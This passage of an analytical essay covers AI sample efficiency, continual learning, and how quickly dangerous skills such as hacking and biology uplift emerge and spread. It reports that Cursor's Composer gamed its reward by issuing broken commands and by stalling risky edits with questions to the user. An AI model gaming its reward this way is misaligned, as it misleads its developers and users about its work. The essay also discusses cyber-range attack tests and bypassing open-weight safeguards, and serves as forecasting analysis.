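Patel favours a related technique, on-policy self-distillation, in which the copy makes its own attempts and the experienced model corrects them token by token. Gou and colleagues tried a version of this on two games, where it kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for their usual method. They suspect that the inexperienced copy rarely reached the good decisions, so the experienced model had no chance to reinforce them. Mirtaheri and colleagues also got mixed results from self-distillation. Distilling experience in general has better support than on-policy self-distillation does.

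A developer can repeat the process. In another test on the games, Gou and colleagues ran five rounds of four attempts per game, clearing the model's experience from its input after each round. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts at each game. For recurring tasks, putting a skill into the weights may therefore take about as many attempts as learning it in the input.

### If every copy taught the others

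Patel's main reply to the optimists is that developers throw away what their models learn at work. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computation goes to serving users, and almost none of it improves the model. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distill what the AI had learned into the shared weights, and every other user would benefit.

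This would raise the full count, because the experience of every deployment would become part of the pretraining corpus. But it could reduce the marginal count to zero for a skill that another copy had already learned. The first copy to learn the skill would still need m examples, unless the added experience had also made the model a better learner.

Copies can also gather experience in parallel. If a skill takes 10,000 attempts that last a day each, one learner needs about 27 years, but 10,000 copies can make the attempts in a day. The model would be no more sample-efficient than before. But part of the sceptical argument is that missing data takes years of real-world activity to produce, and enough copies could produce it very quickly.

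This works only if there are enough occasions to practise. For example, only about a third of the 100 US Senate seats come up for election every two years, and a million copies of a model wouldn't create more races. The copies could help with thousands of local campaigns, but that would teach them to win a Senate race only if the skill carries over well enough.

Pooling also works best when everyone wants the same thing from the model. Knowing how one company's departments fit together is of little use to another company, and one deployment may produce too little data to train on with current methods. Patel says this is why every online-learning product so far has had to learn the same thing from millions of users.

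### What products do now

Most deployed models don't learn from their users in this way. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers collect feedback, train a new version and release it as a separate step, and frontier models don't yet learn continually at scale. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, likewise describes in-context learning and memory as widely used, and changes to weights after deployment as a research topic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated on everyone's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

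Companies instead improve what surrounds the model. Shopify points out that a deployed frontier model is frozen, so lessons from everyday use go into prompts, stored examples, routing rules and harness code. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that agents keep as files and can share with each other. A later feature called "dreaming" reviews many agents' sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, a legal software company, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in Harvey's own tests. These systems pass what one copy learns to others as notes, without changing the model itself.

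The coding tool Cursor does update shared weights from use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report over 400 million requests a day and a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours, which works out to 25 to 33 million requests per version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

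Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updates that each use billions of tokens from users' sessions and take about five hours. In tests with users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are small gains for so much data, though Composer was already a working product and the data cost little extra to collect. Cursor is still exploring how to tailor the model to particular organizations.

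A bad habit in shared weights reaches every user, just as a useful skill does. Composer also learned to game its reward. The team had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and changed the reward.

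Frequent updates also make safety tests outdated. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with good reason to discuss them. If the assistant keeps learning after an outside body has tested it, the test results no longer describe the model people are using. Cursor runs its own tests before releasing each version of Composer, but an outside evaluator would have to repeat its tests several times a day to keep up.

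### Downloading a trained model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of pretraining without having to do it. The full count still includes the pretraining data, but the downloader only has to supply the data for any new skill and the computation to train and run the model.

Those costs can still be high. According to Lee and colleagues, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit in the memory of a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips unless the user compresses its weights further. But anyone who can afford the hardware can download the model and run as many copies as the hardware will hold. They can also fine-tune the model, or distill its experience into its weights as Gou and colleagues did, and then share the new weights with anyone.

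## What has the arrival of dangerous skills depended on so far?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human help. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair important software before such abilities spread.

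Hacking is the clearest case so far of a dangerous skill in a pretrained model. A small marginal count for hacking would mean that most of the skill came from the model's general training, while a large one would mean that a developer had to collect many hacking examples or give the model a lot of practice.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, describes the model's hacking ability as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model can carry out a long task by itself. In an accompanying technical post, Anthropic's security researchers wrote that they hadn't trained the model specifically for these abilities, and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

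That is plausible, because programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge. A programmer repairing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how the program handles input that its developers didn't expect. On Anthropic's account, m for hacking was small because the company had already spent heavily on teaching the model to program, a skill that customers want and that is easy to practise in simulation.

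But a developer can leave hacking off its list of training goals and still supply a lot of data about it. Security researchers publish descriptions of flaws, analyses of past attacks and solutions to practice contests, and a crawl of the web would pick up much of this. An ordinary set of programming exercises could also include security bugs to fix. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model and its tests, Anthropic describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The model then went through substantial post-training. It may well have been trained on more text about hacking than any person could read.

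To find out how much of that text mattered, Anthropic would have to remove it and retrain the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about hazardous biology. Without such an experiment, "we didn't train it to hack" could be true if the marginal count was small, or if it was fairly large but nobody recorded it separately.

There is some evidence that the skills didn't come from pretraining alone. Testers worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, saved at different points in its training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also got better results from a newer version than from the first one it tested. If both versions came from the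 same pretraining, as seems likely, post-training added a good deal of the skill. It isn't public whether that post-training involved security work or only more programming.

GPT-5.5's performance is evidence for the general explanation. Within about two months of Anthropic's announcement, a second company had a model with broadly similar abilities. That would be surprising if the abilities depended on a special collection of data at Anthropic, but less so if both companies had bought similar security exercises, perhaps from the same suppliers. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute expected more gains to follow quickly *if* hacking ability is a by-product of general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* omits the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as the Institute's view,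 which makes it sound more settled than it is.

### Better hacking or more searching?

Epoch AI's June 2026 review distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence of a jump is much better for developing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

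The model's above-trend jump in hacking may have come from better programming and reasoning rather than special training. Anthropic's system card says that the model's general gains were also above the earlier trend, as we would expect in that case.

The numbers for finding flaws look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Across 21 organizations, newly recorded flaws rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But in the same months, Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of the model, enough to read 4 trillion tokens of code at its price of $25 per million input tokens. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

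Epoch AI gives two reasons to take that possibility seriously. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

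Part of the surge in discoveries may therefore have had little to do with either count. Many copies of a model can search different software at the same time, so a developer can find more flaws by paying for more computation, even if the model has learned nothing new.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by having them break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as the institute reported at the time.

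The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a route its designers built in for models to find. Zero Energy, a newer range, has stronger defences and no such route. The results are in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

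| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

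The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the Institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and that the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute intended, although the models had no login details. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But the models had no internet access, and the Institute thinks they can probably do more than this test required.

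The $168 is only the price of using a trained model once. It does not include the cost of the data or computation that OpenAI used to make the model capable of the attack.

According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. Some of those tokens went on learning, because both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the Institute hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. So 73.1 million tokens is roughly an upper limit on how much a model that could already hack had to read and write to deal with this particular network. That is a tiny fraction of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but about 60 times what a 300-action game in ARC-AGI-3 supplies. The full count for the skill also includes GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining and post-training, and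 OpenAI hasn't published the size of either.

### Why none and then all?

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was already setting records on other tests in September. The score on a long attack can change abruptly when a model gets only somewhat better at each part of it, so such a quick rise from no successes to eleven out of eleven doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI found a new source of training data.

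Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model that fails at any step can't recover. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p^32:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Real attacks are less brittle, since a model can retry a step or look for another route. Still, a model that fails every time may be close in ability to one that nearly always succeeds. The Institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

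Other tests show a large improvement but no sudden appearance of the skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares the same two models. On simulated attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges that use real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

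GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even with the same harness. Those games involve no networks or computer code, so extra hacking data can't explain that gain. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI made the model better at investigating unfamiliar things in general, which helped with both the games and hacking. But OpenAI could also have gotten the same test scores by training the model separately on puzzles and on attacks.

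Developers can fairly easily give a model practice at attacking, because they can reset a simulated network and run thousands of attempts on it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has 15 cyber ranges of its own for testing models. It could build similar ones for training, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has, or how many attempts the Astra models made. The public record therefore supports only the modest conclusion that no shortage of data held hacking skill back for long, and that companies mostly had, or could produce, the data they needed.

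### The same model in biology

Mythos Preview's hacking ability can usefully be compared with its ability in biology, because Anthropic assessed the same weights for help with biological and chemical weapons. According to the system card, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, so it applied strong protections anyway. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses are worth pursuing.

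Mythos Preview acted alone in the hacking tests, whereas the biological thresholds concern how much it would help people, so we can't conclude that it was worse at biology by a definite amount. But it made a leap in hacking and received a more limited assessment in biology, and the size of P can't explain that difference, because the pretraining corpus was the same for both.

Controlled trials with beginners show a similar contrast between work on a computer and work at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers written and computer-based problems, beginners with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, the beginners with models also did better than the experts, who had only the internet.

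In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt a series of physical laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned the beginners to work with language models or with the internet alone.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
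| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages in the first row represent about four and five people, so that comparison has very little power to detect a difference. The models may have helped somewhat with individual tasks. People who used them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A combined estimate suggests that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

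One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that textbooks and papers contain the facts a beginner needs for a written problem, but much less of what an experienced technician notices and does by hand, so a model has little text to learn those skills from. Mistakes at the bench may also take days to show, and the person often can't tell which step caused them. Nor can a developer have a model repeat the same physical experiment a thousand times overnight. This is the pattern we would expect if the sceptical argument about missing data were right.

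The laboratory trial, however, measured how well beginners perform with a model's advice. No model learned anything in it, so it doesn't measure a model's marginal count. A model could be capable of giving the right advice and still be of limited use to someone who describes the problem badly or hasn't learned to handle the equipment. In that case, the missing data is the person's own practice. The models in the trial were also more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so we can't infer from its results how much a current model would help.

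Outsiders also don't know what each model was trained on. A developer may filter hazardous biology out of pretraining, suppress it in post-training or block it when the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggest that the amount of data someone would need to restore the knowledge varies greatly between these measures. If a public model gives a poor answer, outsiders usually can't tell which of these measures is responsible.

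### Can a small addition make a weaker model dangerous?

Someone with a model that falls short of a dangerous skill could try to train it further. OpenAI tested this in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a skilled attacker might achieve after downloading it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

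Even with this training, it did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose weights weren't public. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The specially trained version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what people could already do with them.

In this case, low-cost further training of an existing model wasn't enough. Experts at the company that built the model did the training, and they presumably had better data and more computing power than most attackers would. The model's existing abilities apparently limited how much the training could add, as we would expect from the theory of transfer learning.

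A failed attempt puts only a lower limit on m, though. Another team might have succeeded with better exercises or much more practice. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data, which probably made the biological part harder. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to welcome the result.

The finding also applies only to the model that OpenAI tested. The same amount of further training could achieve much more with a stronger starting model, as the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests. A developer that relies on the 2025 result to release a more capable model in 2026 would be assuming that m has stayed the same, even though m depends on the model and the model has changed.

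### How long until anyone can download the skill?

An attacker who can't add a skill to today's open-weight models may not have to wait long for one that already has it. Several estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private:

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
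| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The Institute's estimate comes from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and Epoch AI's from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the general figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from test scores collected by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. His figure is for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

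If hacking ability came entirely from general ability, open-weight models should trail closed models by about the same amount in both. The larger gap in hacking could mean that closed developers gave their models extra training in security work, or that general tests overstate the ability of open-weight models. The difference is weak evidence for either explanation, because the estimates come from different months and use different tests. The gap to the most capable models is also longer than all of these figures, since the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

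If a downloaded model already has a skill, the marginal count for that skill is zero. The full count still mattered because somebody had to produce a capable enough model first, but everyone else had to wait months rather than the time it would take them to repeat the work. The downloader also escapes the restrictions a company can place on its own service. The Decoder notes that users can easily bypass an open-weight model's safeguards because no one controls access to it.

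Developers who are behind can also reduce their costs by learning from the leaders' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI companies, warns about the rise of "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. As with the teacher models in BabyLM, the follower's small data total leaves out everything that went into training the first model.

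Anyone can train an open-weight model further and directly measure m, the number of new examples it needs to become good at hacking. But most developers who publish their weights keep their training data private, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so researchers usually can't find out how many hacking examples were already in the model's training data.

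## Which count should a forecast of dangerous competence use?

A forecast of when AI will have a dangerous skill has to answer three questions: when a developer will first build a model that has the skill, how soon afterward people who would misuse it will get access to it, and what a deployed copy of a model could learn on its own. Each answer depends on a different measure of what it takes to learn the skill.

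The first model with the dangerous skill requires the full count, P + m. But pretraining rarely determines when that model appears, because developers pretrain large models for their ordinary customers anyway, and the dangerous skill draws on the same pretraining. P matters when existing models are too weak to learn the skill from any practical amount of new data, so a better model has to be built first. Otherwise the date depends on m, the number of new examples needed, and on whether anyone can get them.

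Neither count determines how fast a skill spreads once a model has it. Anyone with access to that model and the hardware or money to run it can use the skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel suggests that open models trail closed ones by only a few months because followers train on the leaders' outputs. If he is right, a large m delays the first model with a skill much more than it delays the imitators.

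A forecast of dangerous competence should use the marginal count, which includes only new examples, measured with the best harness anyone is likely to use. What a deployed copy can learn depends on how much experience the job provides and how much the copy learns from the experience in its input.

### A break-in and a recruitment

Two hypothetical skills differ in how easily they can be practiced. One is opening the electronic locks of office buildings by attacking the software that controls them. A developer can copy the software, and each attempt either opens the door or doesn't. The other is recruiting informants, which means winning an official's trust over a year until the official hands over secrets. Nobody can rerun the year, and only a limited number of officials are worth approaching.

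If a model needs m practice attempts, can make C of them at once, and each takes time t, then practice takes about

time = (m/C, rounded up) × t

The numbers below are made up, and m counts attempts instead of tokens.

| Skill and learner | Attempts needed (m) | Attempts at once (C) | Time for each (t) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Locks, learner 100 times as efficient | 100 | 1,000 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
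| Informants | 1,000 | 200 | 1 year | 5 years |
| Informants, learner 100 times as efficient | 10 | 200 | 1 year | 1 year |

The same hundredfold improvement saves 18 hours on the locks and four years on the informants. So a forecaster who is badly wrong about sample efficiency can still get the date for the locks about right, but the date for the informants depends heavily on it. Even the five years may be too short, because lessons from one attempt can't improve others made at the same time, and an official who reports an approach puts the others on guard.

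A thief who got hold of the trained model could use the lock-breaking skill the same evening, but a spy would still need a year, a believable identity and a suitable official for each use. The harm from spying would therefore spread more slowly than the model.

A deployed copy that encounters an unfamiliar lock can try things and see the results immediately, much as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. It might learn to open the lock in one session without any training on that kind of lock. A copy cultivating an official gets replies every day and can learn a good deal about that person, but it finds out only at the end whether its approach worked. It also has to remember a year of correspondence.

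### Testing the sceptical argument

The argument that missing data will hold back dangerous AI is about skills like the second one. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel stresses that nobody can rehearse such skills, and asks what practice environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, puts the weight on the data itself. Together they give a stronger argument than one about reading habits:

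1. A model gets good at most things only by practising them, or from records of other people doing them.
2. For most skills, AI companies have no such practice or records, only text that describes the skill.
3. Simulation can't fill the gap, because the simulator would have to know how real people and markets respond.
4. Practice in the real world is slow, and models need a lot of it.
5. So broad dangerous competence will arrive late, after AI has worked its way through the ordinary economy.

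Reed supports the claim about practice by pointing to how uneven models are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks, where each engineer spends about a week making an environment to correct one observed failure. He argues that if training in such environments carried over well to other work, the companies would have shown it by now.

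The best reply is that a model may not have to practise the whole skill. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives a toy example in which most of what a learner needs has quick feedback and a small part has very slow feedback. The average wait for feedback is then much shorter than the longest wait. If 99% of recruiting informants consisted of things a model could practise with feedback after an hour, such as conversation and planning, and 1% needed a full year, the average would be

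0.99 × 1 hour + 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 89 hours

That is under four days. As a real example, Cotra mentions OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained with a horizon of only about two minutes even though games last about 20. Its overall strategy was mediocre, and it beat people largely through its skill at fast combat. Cotra isn't sure how typical this is, and the slow 1% could be the part that decides whether an official talks. So practice matters, but nobody knows how much of it has to be at the skill itself.

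Reed illustrates the problem of missing records by asking how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that making AI good at it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most skills are in that position today. Even plenty of writing about a skill may not help. Claude can write convincingly about the card game Dominion, which has a large literature of strategy advice, but Reed says it isn't great at playing the game.

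This argument is persuasive about skills in general but less so about dangerous ones. Hacking had plenty of data, as the models of 2026 showed. Besides programming, Reed exempts some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI companies do that work and can learn from it. Fraud and manipulation consist largely of communication. Even recruiting an informant by message has more relevant data than knife fighting, because the recruiter sends and receives text.

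Reed makes two objections to simulation. The first is that a model improving itself in a data centre can't measure whether it is really getting better. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic marking on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing test. His title comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His second objection is that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a simulator can't work out what millions of customers will choose if they don't know yet themselves.

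The point about customers applies to markets and elections but hardly to locks, because a lock's software behaves the same way whoever attacks it. Poor marking is a more general problem, but misuse often doesn't need reliable skill. Suppose a model posing as a spy succeeds with only one official in a hundred. If 300 copies each approached a different official, and the approaches were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Practice in a flawed simulator might be enough to reach that 1% success rate.

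Where practice is slow, developers hope to make models learn from less of it. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether models that learn inefficiently can do that research. Reed doubts that the plan would help where no data exists. He also doesn't see how researchers could choose between methods of learning on the job without real and varied problems to test them on.

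Both replies are weaker than they look. No data exists before the first attempt, but a quick learner creates some by trying, and the efficient recruiter in the table needs only ten attempts. Researchers can also invent unfamiliar problems, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, and automated researchers could invent many more. But those games give feedback within minutes or hours, while a realistic test of learning over a year takes a year. Automated research will therefore probably improve learning from quick feedback first.

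The conclusion concerns *broad* competence, so it doesn't predict when the first dangerous skill will appear. AI could also be disruptive while a data gap remains. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly, because another copy costs only the computation to run it. People would keep an advantage where collecting data, training and running a model cost more than wages, and where the work changes faster than a developer can retrain the model.

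Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years, so he doesn't claim that we will always be safe. But he suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with models internally. That seems wrong for skills like lock-breaking, which a developer can train in a data centre before any customer sees the model.

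### The same gap, different fears

Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard both think current algorithms lack something fundamental, but only Bouchard concludes from this that general intelligence is far off. The LessWrong essay originally called their conclusions nearly opposite. Byrnes commented that the conclusions sounded very compatible to him, and the author then changed the sentence to say that the two differ about risk and timelines.

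Byrnes defends the gap with a test that allows the machine prior learning. Any known general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, then get 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because otherwise somebody would have done this instead of what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author is less sure, and gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some refinements and about two years of varied real driving, could match a human driver, though it would be too big for the computer in a car.

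Even if Byrnes is right about the gap, a forecaster can't tell from its size how long it will last. That depends on the chance that someone closes it in a given year. At 1% a year, the chance within ten years is about 10%, and at 5% a year it is about 40%. If a discovery led to general intelligence at once, Bouchard's odds of under one in a thousand by the end of 2032 would require the yearly chance of that discovery to be below about 0.014%, which is a very confident claim about research nobody has done. A delay between discovery and use would make the claim easier to defend, but one commenter on the essay points out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a central part of training for every frontier model within 2025.

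Byrnes's view would also change forecasts of how quickly human-level systems would spread. If a gaming graphics card were enough to train one, the thousandth might arrive soon after the first, and controls on large data centres would do little. The essay's author thinks the training would need at least a thousand times as much computation as the best such card can supply. He is much less confident that *running* a finished system would need a data centre.

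### Pricing the whole training run

Forecasters have dealt with the cost of learning in quite different ways. Cotra's report from 2020 tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It became one of the best-known forecasts in the field. For its main estimates, it used the formula

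training computation = F × H × K × P^α

Here P is the number of parameters, not pretraining tokens. F is the amount of computation the model does to process as much information as a person takes in during one second. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires.

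Cotra worked out what it would cost to train a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, an F of 10^11 operations, a horizon of one hour, a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8:

1. 3 billion to the power 0.8 is about 38 million.
2. Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 65 billion stretches of experience, each an hour long.
3. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by 10^11 gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million at the price she assumed.

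Both counts appear in this example. The training takes 65 billion hours of play (more than seven million years), and the finished model then learns each new game in hours. In 2020 Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of such learning. Astra has since provided one, at least for small games, though OpenAI hasn't published what its training cost.

The report applies the same reasoning to transformative AI. Cotra argued that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to take over unfamiliar jobs or do original research. A small marginal count was therefore one requirement of the training. She counted the training once, for a model that people would then run in many copies, and did not count it again for each skill.

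The hard part was deciding how much training that would take. Cotra compared it with several biological processes, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these estimates:

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
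| Brain-sized network, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra then projected cheaper computing, better algorithms and rising budgets, and reached a median date of about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance before 2030.

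The horizon was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. Changing it from a second to a year multiplies the computation by more than 30 million, for the same reason that the informants in the invented example take years and the locks take hours. But the formula turns experience into computation, so it can't represent experience that nobody can get. The report also doesn't forecast the first dangerous skill. In 2020 she already listed writing code among the short-horizon tasks, which models could learn long before they transformed the economy.

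### Counting only the additions

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared additions that people can make to a model after its main training. They measured each addition by its "compute-equivalent gain". The gain is 5 if a model trained with computation C does as well with the addition as a model trained with 5C does without it. The table gives some of their estimates.

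| Addition | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the input | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
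| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people could afford these sums than could afford to train a frontier model. The researchers therefore suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting before a model reaches a level of ability considered dangerous.

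The estimates use other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues weren't confident in any single one. They measure savings in computation, not data, and leave out the labour of developing the technique. The gains also don't show how much an attacker could improve a current model. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so an attacker can't gain the same advantage again. That may be one reason why OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous achieved so little. There is still a case for a buffer, because someone can invent a new technique after a release, and nobody can recall a downloaded model.

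### What a current forecast counts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecast on programming tasks rather than the brain. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and then models how much AI speeds up AI research. The group notes that an earlier model that shared Cotra's approach predicted general AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than that model assumed, and with updated figures the earlier model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

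The model has no separate term for data and assumes progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might turn out to be a bottleneck. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked years earlier whether GPT-3 was already sample-efficient, named data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he doubted that automating AI research required solving either. He thought models could learn from everything their deployed copies do and developers could quickly build new practice environments, and he expected solutions to follow once research sped up.

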